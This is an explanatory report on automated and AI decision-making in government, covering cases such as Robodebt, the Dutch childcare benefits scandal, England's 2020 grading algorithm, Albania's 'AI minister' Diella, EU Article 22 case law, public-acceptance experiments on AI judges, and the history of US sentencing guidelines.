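The United Arab Emirates wants to use AI to monitor laws after they take effect, as well as to help draft them. In April 2025 its government announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office, attached to the cabinet's secretariat. *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) describes a system that would help propose and draft regulations, simulate their effects before they are issued, and measure those effects in real time afterwards. Human legislators would approve and issue every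 regulation.

A UAE government white paper of January 2026 describes a "regulatory digital twin", a machine-readable copy of all the country's legislation, regulation and case law. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, officials could use it to check how a proposed law would interact with existing ones, and could use its measurements to decide on "local adjustments" to legislation. The stated principles include human oversight, transparency, secure and ethical use, and putting the coherence and clarity of the law ahead of speed.

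The cabinet secretariat nevertheless expects the system to cut the time it takes to make a law from months to weeks. Neither account reports a law drafted by the system or a measured saving. If a regulation takes 26 weeks, with 4 for drafting, 12 for public consultation and 10 for review by other ministries, a model that drafted it instantly would still leave 22 weeks. To get down to a few weeks, the government would have to shorten consultation and review, when people outside the drafting team find mistakes.

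Constant measurement could be more valuable than speed, since legislatures often pass a law and never check whether it worked. But when laws are revised quickly, it is easy to mistake chance for a real effect. If a city averages 15 scooter injuries a month, the count will typically vary by about 4 in either direction by chance. A rise from 12 one month to 18 the next is almost no evidence about the speed limit's effect, and a ministry that lowered the limit in response would probably see injuries fall anyway and credit the lower limit. It could avoid this mistake by deciding in advance how long to wait and how large a change would justify a revision. This would also help riders and businesses, who need time to learn a rule before it changes.

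## Automated decisions in welfare, education and procurement

When software applies a law to individuals, one faulty rule can affect hundreds of thousands of people before a court stops it. Australia, the Netherlands and England have all had scandals of this kind, mostly involving simple rules and statistics rather than advanced AI. Sweden has let software decide routine tax matters for decades with much less trouble. The main differences are the quality of the data, the fairness of the rule and who had to correct mistakes.

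### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government ran a debt-recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, against people who had claimed welfare benefits. A claimant's entitlement depended on her income in each fortnight, but her tax return showed only her income for the year. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, the system compared the two and issued a debt notice without human oversight if the claimant seemed to have been overpaid. To compare them, it spread the year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging.

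Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100.

| | Income per fortnight while working | Income per fortnight while on benefit | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
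|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | $2,000 | $0 | $500 | $6,500 |
| After averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 | $50 | $650 |

She correctly received $6,500. Averaging makes it look as if she was due only $650, so she gets a bill for $5,850 that she never owed. The method is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

The student could clear her name with payslips. But the scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so some people needed payslips more than five years old. Others could not respond to the letters because of disability or distress, and private debt collectors pursued some of them.

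The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. It collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

Many people noticed the error early. An appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme carried on, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt. Officials also ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, the year the Federal Court ruled against it. In 2020 the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero.

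A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). The software did what its designers intended, so more testing of the code would not have prevented the harm. The scheme could have ended years earlier if a rule had required agencies to suspend a formula once a tribunal rejected it, until a higher court ruled.

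### Dutch childcare benefits and SyRI

The Dutch tax authority, which paid parents advances towards childcare costs, combined a risk score with a harsh rule for recovering money. From 2013 a self-learning model scored parents' claims for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model used whether a parent had Dutch nationality as a factor, and the officials could not see why a claim had scored highly.

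Much of the financial damage came from the rule for reclaiming benefits, which did not depend on AI. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share could lose the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and a mother paid €1,700 of her €2,000 share. If the authority had recalculated the benefit as the same proportion of the €11,700 actually paid, it would have reclaimed €250, but under the all-or-nothing rule it reclaimed the full €10,000.

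The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and some lost their homes or jobs. A lawyer for a group of families noticed the pattern, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament kept pressing the issue. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned its earlier view that the law required all-or-nothing recovery. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. It promised victims at least €30,000 each, but many waited years for their cases to be settled.

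Human review did little to protect these parents, because the reviewers did not know why the model had flagged a claim and applied the same harsh rule to any problem they found. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the checks more fairly, but a mother who was €300 short would still have faced a €10,000 bill.

A second Dutch case ended before anyone had counted the system's errors. The System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and the authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The government would not disclose how the model worked. Civil-society groups challenged the law authorising SyRI, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law offered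 too little transparency and too few safeguards to justify the intrusion. The government did not appeal.

The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, which would have been almost impossible because people did not know the system had flagged them. The Dutch court could consider the whole scheme, whereas the Australian tribunal decided one debt at a time. The disadvantage of acting so early is that nobody learned whether a more open version of SyRI would have found fraud accurately.

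### England's 2020 grades

In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its school examinations. The regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. It expected the estimates to be generous, so it used a statistical model to keep national results close to those of earlier years. For each grade in an A-level subject, the model began by calculating the share of a school's pupils who should get it:

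share = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in the previous three years. The model used earlier exam results to predict *q*, the share of this year's pupils who would get the grade, and *p*, the share of the previous pupils who would have got it. The proportion of this year's pupils with earlier results on record is *r*.

Suppose 10 per cent of a school's chemistry pupils used to get an A. Every pupil in this year's class has earlier results, which predict that 20 per cent will get an A (*q*), compared with 15 per cent predicted for previous classes (*p*). Ofqual's model adds the difference of five percentage points to the school's past share, giving 15 per cent, or three pupils in a class of 20. If six pupils would have earned an A in the exam, those ranked fourth, fifth and sixth get a lower grade, and no evidence about their own work can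 change that. The model could match the national average very well and still be wrong about these pupils. In very small classes, Ofqual used the teachers' estimates instead. Private schools have more small classes, so their pupils benefited more often from generous estimates.

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. Nearly 40 per cent of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates, and protests began at once. Four days later the government gave every pupil the teacher's grade, or the model's if that was higher. The government corrected the grades quickly partly because pupils all got their results on the same day and had teachers who could explain what had happened, whereas Robodebt's victims received their letters separately over several years, without that help.

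The correction created other problems. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and universities had to find room for students they had turned away. Schools with cautious teachers also lost out to schools with optimistic ones. Without exams, no formula could have determined what each pupil would have achieved, but Ofqual could have reduced the harm by letting schools present evidence about individual pupils before universities relied on the grades.

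### Where automation has worked

Sweden began to automate tax decisions in the late 1970s and has automated routine decisions on income tax since 1994. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) examined income tax, parental benefit and learner drivers' permits. It concluded that automation had made the agencies more effective and efficient, but that they did too little to control and follow up the decisions. Legal certainty, meaning that people can rely on getting the result the law prescribes, also improved in most cases, but the office warned that errors could have major consequences for individuals.

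Income tax suits software because the law defines most of it in numbers. An employee's tax depends on her pay, her deductions and where she lives, and the tax agency already holds most of these facts. In Sweden, employers have reported each employee's pay every month since 2019. The agency sends her a return with the figures filled in, she corrects any errors, and software then calculates the tax. If she notices a mistake later, she can ask the agency to reconsider for free, and then go to court.

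Monthly pay records like these would have shown that the Australian student stopped working halfway through the year, and she would have seen the figures before the agency used them. Australia's mistake was to fill a gap in its records with an assumption and then ask the claimant to disprove it.

Good registers need constant upkeep, though. Swedish sickness and parental benefits depend on a figure for a person's expected income, and the Social Insurance Agency makes about nine million decisions a year on that figure. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) reported that old information made benefits too low in around 40,000 cases a year, or about one for every 225 decisions. A person using last year's salary would get the amount wrong just as a program would. Underpayments are also easy to miss, because a parent who receives slightly too little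 gets no letter warning of the error.

Sweden also uses AI that learns from data, but mainly to choose whom to check. The tax agency has used machine learning since at least 2011, according to the University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems*. One model compares each person's reported income with that of taxpayers in similar situations and flags unusual figures. A hairdresser who reports half as much as other hairdressers may be hiding cash, or she may have been ill for six months, so the agency has good reason to question her, but her low figure alone is weak grounds for billing her for more tax.

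The Social Insurance Agency used a model to pick out suspicious claims from parents who had stayed home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained data on 6,129 people the agency investigated in 2017. The model had chosen 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The agency refused to release the data, so the journalists got it from the body that supervises it.

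Without the 1,047 randomly selected cases, nobody could tell how many mistakes the model missed or whom it had unfairly singled out. If investigators found mistakes in 30 per cent of the random claims and 45 per cent of the model's, the model would be finding mistakes more often than chance. An auditor could also check whether women or immigrants made up a larger share of the innocent people selected by the model than of the innocent people in the random group. Amnesty International called on the agency to abandon the model in 2024, arguing that it disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. Sweden's good record with tax calculations is therefore not evidence that its fraud models are accurate or fair.

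Social assistance, a last-resort payment for people with almost no money, is harder to automate because officials have to judge what a household needs. The town of Trelleborg automated some of these decisions, and several court cases followed, AlgorithmWatch reports. In interviews, staff in two Swedish municipalities defended automation as a way to handle more applications or spend more time with clients, not to make better decisions. The extra time may still help, for example if a social worker uses it to find out why a family keeps falling behind with the rent.

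An agency can make automation safer by letting software approve clear claims while officials decide every claim likely to be refused. Wrong approvals would cost the state some money, but nobody would lose an income because of a software error. The agency would save less than it would by automating every decision, especially on a benefit it often refuses.

### What carries over to newer AI

Robodebt used arithmetic, Ofqual's model was a statistical formula, and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule came from an interpretation of the law. Only the Dutch and Swedish risk models learned from data, and none of these systems was an LLM. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of how accurate a modern system would be. An LLM could use the student's payslips to detect that her job ended in December and flag that averaging made no sense.

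But more capable AI would not correct an unfair rule. If the law required a system to reclaim €10,000 over a missing €300, a system that followed instructions perfectly would do so. More capable AI also would not change who bears the burden of proof. A government wanting to recover money quickly could use an LLM to write more persuasive demands just as easily as to check whether the debts were real.

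LLMs would also make some errors harder to prove. A lawyer could recalculate a Robodebt notice on paper and show a court that the same formula had produced all the others. An LLM that reads each file separately may treat two similar claimants differently, so the victims might have no shared formula to challenge. An agency could reduce this problem by using the LLM only to extract facts, such as the dates of a job, and fixed rules to calculate the debt. Claimants could then check the facts and the calculation separately.

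AI could also help people object. Robodebt's tribunal decisions were scattered across many cases, and software could have found within weeks that tribunals kept rejecting the same method. But people had already warned the government, so what was missing was a duty to act on the warning.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has promised AI a much larger role than any of these systems has. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, until then a chatbot on the government's services website, would become a minister. It would manage and award all public contracts and make them "100% free of corruption", according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025). That would put it on one of the top two rungs of the ladder, where a program's decision takes effect without a person's approval.

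Rama has since described a smaller role for Diella. In a speech published by the Albanian Government, he said that the competent commission would still make the final decision, using information from Diella, and that anyone could check the process by hand. Diella would then be making recommendations, but EUISS (2025), an EU research institute, points out that it could still shape the result because it would sort and frame what the commission sees.

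There is no public evidence that Diella has decided a tender. Rama said in the same speech that the move to AI was at an advanced stage. But in September 2026 the head of the Public Procurement Agency said the project was still in development and its staff had only just finished the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). The government may not use Diella for tenders at all. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, understands that the state's IT agency, AKSHI, will buy a different system for them. Rama has also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for some procurement tasks, as Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports.

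Diella's title overstates its legal status. Presidential decrees in September 2025 gave Rama responsibility for creating a virtual minister, and 39 opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those passages. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. It held that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, according to the text of the decision in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026).

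The government won largely because the court found that the decrees had little effect. Their wording could affect the prime minister individually, but it created no new powers or structures, and the case did not concern an actual constitutional office-holder. The court also found that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute between state bodies. The decrees remain in force but can't give Diella a minister's authority. If an AI system awarded a contract on its own, a losing bidder could argue that nobody with legal power had made the decision.

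The 2024 amendments to Albania's procurement law let AI help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions and monitor contracts, according to Brojka. They also allow software to freeze a tender when a bidder complains and unfreeze it after the response. If the software unfroze a tender too soon, an agency might sign the contract before anyone had dealt with the complaint. The amendments don't specify which institution would be liable if that happened.

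Brojka also warns that a system trained on past tenders could learn to favour the firms that won them corruptly. If a bribed official gave most road contracts to one company, the system would treat that company's size, location and prices as signs of a good bidder. An agency could avoid this by scoring bids with published weights instead of training a model on past winners.

The people who run the system could also be corrupt. Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, which built and manages Diella, over claims that its officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. They have charged the agency's director, who is under house arrest. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella for wrongdoing.

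Diella's face and voice belong to an actor, Anila Bisha, who sued the government in February 2026. She says she agreed to their use only for the website's assistant and that nobody asked her about a minister, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* reports that her contract ended on 31 December 2025, and Newsbomb's *Αλβανίδα ηθοποιός μηνύει την κυβέρνηση Ράμα για χρήση του προσώπου της* reports that she is claiming €1 million. The government calls the lawsuit meaningless. The dispute is about her image rather than AI's right to govern, but it shows how little the government prepared for the appointment.

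### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits how far governments can automate decisions. Article 22 in effect prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects on a person, unless one of three exceptions applies: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Governments mostly rely on the third exception. *Automatiserat beslutsfattande inom offentlig förvaltning* (Hentschel Lund, 2024) examines how this exception applies to Swedish social insurance. A parliament can therefore still automate benefit decisions, provided the law authorising them includes safeguards.

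The word "solely" left a large gap. An agency could have software score every claim, ask an official to approve the results, and say that a person had decided. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

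The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that buys risk scores or calculates its own. But it is hard to tell when an official draws strongly on a score, because officials may often reach the decision a tool recommends without seeing its advice, as the Dane County bail trial showed. Withholding some scores at random, as that court did, would give an agency better evidence of how much the scores influence decisions.

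It is also unclear whether Article 22 covers a score that only triggers an investigation, as in the Dutch childcare system. Being asked a few questions about an invoice may not affect someone significantly, but going a year without payments while officials investigate surely does. In February 2025 the Court of Justice also ruled that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to a clear explanation of how the system used their data, and that giving them a complicated formula is not enough.

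National laws have since diverged. Finland changed its law in 2023 to let public authorities automate decisions that need no case-by-case judgement, or for which an official has already made that judgement. People must write the rules in advance, which excludes systems that learn their own, and anyone affected must be able to ask for a free review. These conditions closely match those that have worked in Swedish taxation. They also rule out an LLM as the decision-maker, even if it became more accurate than the written rules.

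Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in most circumstances, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 to list when automated decisions are allowed.

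The British approach leaves more room to use AI as it improves, but it relies on people to object after the decision. A claimant wrongly told she owed a debt would have a right to human help, but to use it she would have to open the letter, understand it and be well enough to reply, which many of Robodebt's victims were not.

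## What the public and judges say they would accept

In 2021, pollsters reported that half of Europeans would give seats in parliament to an algorithm. In October 2026, LBC reported that only 4 per cent of British people would trust AI to make decisions in government. Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording and on who else might make the decision, so these figures don't show that support collapsed.

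### Polls about politicians and algorithms

The higher figure comes from *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), by the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain. In January 2021 the center asked 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States how they would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving the seats to an algorithm that would use their data "to maximise your interests". In Europe, 51 per cent were in favour. Support ranged from 66 per cent in Spain to 31 per cent in Britain, and it was highest among people aged 25 to 34. In China, 75 per cent were in favour.

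The survey question was about having fewer members of parliament, not none, although the university headlined its press release *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. It was also worded on the assumption that the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests. Respondents who doubted this could not answer "I don't know", although the survey offered that option on several other topics.

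The same people were much more cautious about letting AI decide their own affairs. After being told that AI is often more accurate than humans, only about a third preferred it to a human for decisions on their welfare payments or a work visa, and a quarter preferred it for a mortgage. It is odd to trust an algorithm with a vote on the whole welfare system but not with one's own claim. Some respondents may have been expressing a low opinion of politicians, since they also ranked ending corruption as the most important step towards restoring their belief in democracy.

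Two years earlier, the university had reported that *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019). That poll covered 2,500 adults, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). It asked about important decisions on running the country and covered a different mix of countries, so the two polls don't show that support doubled by 2021.

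LBC attributes the 4 per cent figure to Peter Barclay, a computer scientist at Edinburgh Napier University, but gives no survey, question, sample or date, so the figure is very weak evidence of what British people think. In IE University's poll, 31 per cent of Britons were in favour, 4 per cent strongly and 27 per cent somewhat, so a journalist could have reported either 4 or 31 per cent from the same answers. LBC's figure may have nothing to do with that poll.

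A later edition of the university's survey asked about some uses in which AI only helps. According to Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational "AI divide"*, 79 per cent of Europeans were comfortable with AI helping people look for jobs and 77 per cent supported using it to manage city traffic, while 34 per cent of young Europeans would trust an AI app to vote for them. But voting differs from managing traffic in many ways besides how much AI decides. To find out whether people object to AI having authority or to any use of it in politics, researchers have to keep the decision the same and change only AI's role.

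### AI as adviser or decider on policy

In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) ran an online experiment with 572 people. The researchers described three ways of dividing the European Union's budget among policy areas: politicians decide, an algorithm decides, or politicians choose from the algorithm's suggestions. Participants then judged three kinds of legitimacy: whether citizens' views count (input), whether the process is fair and open (throughput), and whether the results are good (output).

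Participants tended to regard decisions made by the algorithm alone as illegitimate. They rated the existing arrangement, in which politicians act alone, highest on input, but their ratings of process and results showed no difference between politicians acting alone and politicians advised by AI.

In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines and found much the same. Participants rated human decisions slightly higher than AI-supported ones on input, with no detectable difference on the other two measures. Telling people that energy supply was a matter of national security did not detectably change this, so a government can't assume that a crisis will make AI more acceptable.

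These ratings are more favourable than a general poll would suggest. In a 2023 German survey cited by Lünich and colleagues, only about 15 per cent favoured using AI in political decisions. People who dislike the general idea may still accept a particular use once they know an official makes the choice. Support can also fall when a question becomes more personal. About half of Germans accept onshore wind farms in general, but only 35 per cent accept one within 500 metres of their home. People who rate an AI-assisted siting decision in a survey might feel differently if the turbine were near their own home.

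In both experiments, AI advice lowered ratings only of input legitimacy, meaning whether citizens' views count. Lünich and colleagues note that earlier studies found no gain in input legitimacy from indirect participation, such as having AI collect opinions from social media. Letting residents help set the criteria for choosing a site might work better, though neither experiment tested this.

### A day in robot court

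The most detailed evidence on courts comes from *Having Your Day in Robot Court* by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022). In September 2020, they gave each of 1,710 Americans one of three stories in which a court rules against a man. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In the second, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he faces sentencing for manslaughter because a bank teller had a fatal heart attack while he was robbing her.

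The researchers randomly varied three other details: whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker weighed each factor. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent. Participants rated how fair the procedure was, from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings, calculated from the study's published estimates.

| Case | Human judge | AI judge | Gap |
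|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

People preferred the human judge in all three cases, by an average of 0.47 points, but their ratings depended more on the type of case than on whether the judge was human or AI. For example, they rated an AI judge's manslaughter sentence as fairer than a human judge's ruling on the camera.

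Chen and colleagues emphasise that the gap did not vary significantly between cases, although one might expect people to want a human much more when prison is at stake. The study was too small to firmly establish that the gap is the same across cases. The gap was 0.2 points wider for the prison sentence than for the refund, with a margin of error of more than 0.4 points either way, so the true difference could be zero or large.

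In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people, enough to measure the effects more precisely. Ratings were 0.58 points lower for the AI judge, 0.29 higher with a hearing and 0.30 higher when the reasoning was easy to follow. The last two effects were about the same for both kinds of judge, so a simple sum describes the results well:

*F* = *b* − 0.58*A* + 0.29*H* + 0.30*E*

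Here *F* is the fairness rating, and *b* is the rating for a human judge who holds no hearing and whose reasoning is hard to follow. *A* is 1 for an AI judge, *H* is 1 if there is a hearing, and *E* is 1 if the reasoning is easy to follow; otherwise each is 0. An AI judge that offers a hearing and clear reasoning is rated *b* + 0.01, almost the same as a human judge who offers neither.

This matters where courts can't afford hearings. Utah's judges, for example, decided bail from a file, and some defendants might prefer a hearing before a machine to no hearing. But if the human judge also offers a hearing and clear reasoning, she is ahead again, by 0.58 points. Participants also read that the hearing let the algorithm assess John's credibility and emotions. If a real system could not do that, its hearings might be worth less to the people in them.

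The researchers also asked participants what they believed about each judge, to try to explain the gap. Doubts about the AI judge's accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, and doubts about its thoroughness for 27 per cent. The belief that it understood John less well accounted for 12 per cent, and the belief that he had less of a voice for only 2 per cent. If this is right, published evidence that AI makes fewer mistakes could do more to persuade people than a sympathetic manner.

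That conclusion is less certain than the size of the gap, because the researchers could randomly assign judges but not participants' beliefs about them. Someone who simply dislikes the idea of a machine judge may call it both unfair and inaccurate, which would make it look as if doubts about accuracy had caused the low fairness rating. Participants doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though the story described it as accurate, so a court's own figures might not persuade them either.

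### A brief human review is enough to satisfy most people

Most courts plan to use AI to advise judges, which the first robot court experiments did not test. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested it in two experiments with 7,651 participants. They compared a human judge, an algorithm, and a human judge who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. Overall, people rated a judge advised by the algorithm as fair as a judge working alone. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found the same pattern with 264 people, though a sample that small could easily miss a small difference between the assisted and unassisted judge.

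The larger study also varied how thoroughly the judge reviewed the case, and even a brief review closed the gap completely. This helps courts win public acceptance of AI advice, but it also removes one of the pressures on them to check that advice properly. The public might consider a one-minute glance at each recommendation as fair as a 15-minute check, although the judge would catch far fewer mistakes. The researchers call this danger "human-washing", where a token human review makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

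The results also differed between groups. Human review closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a lecture on the experiments (Hermstrüwer, 2026), reports that Black participants rated the assisted judge as less fair than White participants did. The abstracts don't explain why. Perhaps some Black Americans trust neither the algorithm nor the judge who is supposed to check it, in which case adding a reviewer would do little to reassure them. A court that looked only at the average rating could overlook the people who were still dissatisfied.

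### How judicial staff use AI

The best-known survey of people who work in the justice system measured their use of AI rather than their willingness to let it decide. UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) reports that in 2023, 93 per cent of respondents were familiar with AI and 44 per cent already used tools such as ChatGPT for work. Only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. Even if all of them used AI for work, about four out of five users would have had neither guidelines nor training.

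More than 500 people from 96 countries took part in the survey, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Guidelines for the use of AI Systems by Judiciary* (2024). That averages about five or six per country, too few to describe any one court system. The survey also covered "judicial operators", a broader group than judges. Someone who asked ChatGPT to tidy an email could count as a user, just like someone who had it draft a ruling.

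The UN Development Programme reports in *Asia-Pacific risks widening justice gaps* that about 73 per cent of respondents wanted mandatory regulation. Judicial staff evidently wanted AI regulated even though they used it themselves. The figures on guidance may be out of date, since courts in several countries have issued rules since 2023, but staff may still lack training.

Judges' behaviour is a better guide than this survey to whether they would accept AI's advice about who should win. The bail judges in Utah, for instance, mostly rejected advice to release defendants. The senior English judges who have spoken about AI rulings disagree with one another, and their speeches don't show how many colleagues share each view.

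### From acceptance to legitimacy

People obey the law partly because they think it is applied fairly, so public acceptance matters in practice. If a court's rulings seemed unfair, more people might ignore them. But the experiments measured ratings, not obedience, so they can't show whether a half-point difference on a seven-point scale would lead anyone to ignore a court order.

Acceptance also doesn't prove that a procedure deserves it. Most people approved of an assisted judge who barely reviewed the case, but their approval isn't a good reason for courts to stop reviewing cases. People might also reject a program that made fewer mistakes than judges and treated defendants more equally. A satisfied majority may overlook a minority whom the procedure treats badly.

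Opinions could change with experience, as Vos expects in small disputes. Participants in the 2020 and 2021 court experiments had to imagine an AI judge before ChatGPT existed. People who now use chatbots every day may find a hearing before a machine more natural, or they may have seen chatbots make enough confident mistakes to trust such a hearing less. Experience can also turn people against a system, as it did in England within days of the 2020 exam results.

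A small-claims court could learn more about what people would accept by randomly assigning those who agree to take part to either an AI or a judge. After the ruling, it could ask them how fair the process was and report the losers' answers separately, since winners have less reason to complain. It could also count how many losers in each group paid without being forced to.

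## How earlier handovers of judgement grew and shrank

Long before AI, legislatures handed decisions to rulebooks, expert agencies and central banks, and they or the courts sometimes took them back. This history helps to test the fear that a delegated role can only grow.

The American legal scholar Roscoe Pound, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Law*, thought that legal systems move back and forth between wide discretion and strict, detailed rules. Discretion lets new moral ideas into the law, but its results vary with the official, so people demand rules. Rules then give bad results in unusual cases, and discretion returns. In the nineteenth century, American courts tried to replace the standard of reasonable care with fixed rules. Anyone crossing a railway had to "stop, look and listen", and anyone who boarded a moving railway car was automatically negligent. The attempt failed,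 and many states went to the other extreme, leaving every question of negligence to juries.

Pound gives no timetable for these swings, so almost any history would fit the pattern. His more useful observation is that discretion survives in disguise under strict rules. For instance, a judge who dislikes the result of a rule may find the facts in a way that avoids that result.

### Sentencing by grid

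In American federal sentencing, the handover of judgement to guidelines grew and then shrank within about twenty years. It is the closest precedent for letting a computer program decide cases, because the guidelines worked much like one.

Before the sentencing guidelines, a federal judge could give a kidnapper anything from probation to life in prison, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Mistretta v. United States (1989)*. Judges did not have to explain their sentences, and appeals against them rarely succeeded. A parole commission then decided when to release each prisoner. On average, prisoners served 58 per cent of their sentences, according to *Fifteen Years of Guidelines Sentencing*, a review for the U.S. Sentencing Commission by Hofer, Loeffler and colleagues (2004).

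This system assumed that prison could reform people. By the 1970s few officials still believed that, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice. The U.S. Senate, in its own brief, recalled its members' long concern about "widespread disparities" between federal courts. Liberals such as Senator Edward Kennedy feared that the disparities harmed minorities, while conservatives such as Senator Strom Thurmond thought judges were too lenient. Both sides agreed that judges had too much freedom, though they disagreed about how long sentences should be. In 1984 Congress created the Sentencing Commission to write binding guidelines, which first appeared in 1987.

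The Commission studied 10,000 detailed case reports and more than 100,000 other sentences. It based the starting level for each type of crime on the average prison term, and used statistics to find which facts had raised or lowered sentences, and by how much. D'Amato had proposed something similar for his computer judge ten years earlier. But the Commission also corrected what it thought past judges had got wrong. For example, it made prison more likely for fraud and tax evasion because judges had punished them more lightly than thefts of similar sums.

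A simplified guide from the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) gives the steps for calculating the sentencing range of, say, a man with no criminal record who robs a shopkeeper at gunpoint.

1. Robbery starts at offence level 20.
2. Brandishing a gun adds 5 levels, making 25.
3. The man admits his guilt, and the judge takes off 2 levels, leaving 23.
4. With no record, he falls into category I, the lowest of six categories of criminal history.
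5. The judge finds level 23 and category I on a grid, which gives a range of 46 to 57 months.

The full grid has 43 levels and 258 boxes. These are a few of them, in months.

| Offence level | Category I | Category III | Category VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 41–51 | 51–63 | 84–105 |
| 23 | 46–57 | 57–71 | 92–115 |
| 25 | 57–71 | 70–87 | 110–137 |

If the man agrees to plead guilty early, the prosecutor can ask the judge to take off one more level, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *An Overview of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*. That would lower the range to 41 to 51 months. If he goes to trial and loses, he will probably get neither reduction and face 57 to 71 months. The grid therefore took power from judges and gave some of it to prosecutors, who choose the charges and can reward a plea.

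Until 2005, judges had to stay within the range unless a case had a feature that the Commission had not adequately considered. A judge who thought 46 months was too long for this robber usually had to impose it anyway.

### Complaints, and the Booker ruling

The guidelines survived their first serious challenge in 1989, when the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Congress could let a commission write them. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, calling the Commission "a sort of junior-varsity Congress". He argued that voters lose control if Congress can pass difficult questions to unelected officials.

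Critics also complained that the guidelines were rigid and harsh. The typical federal offender sentenced in 1984 served just under 25 months, while one sentenced in 2002 could expect to serve almost 50. Hofer and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the guidelines and the rest to the end of parole, new mandatory minimum sentences and a change in the mix of crimes.

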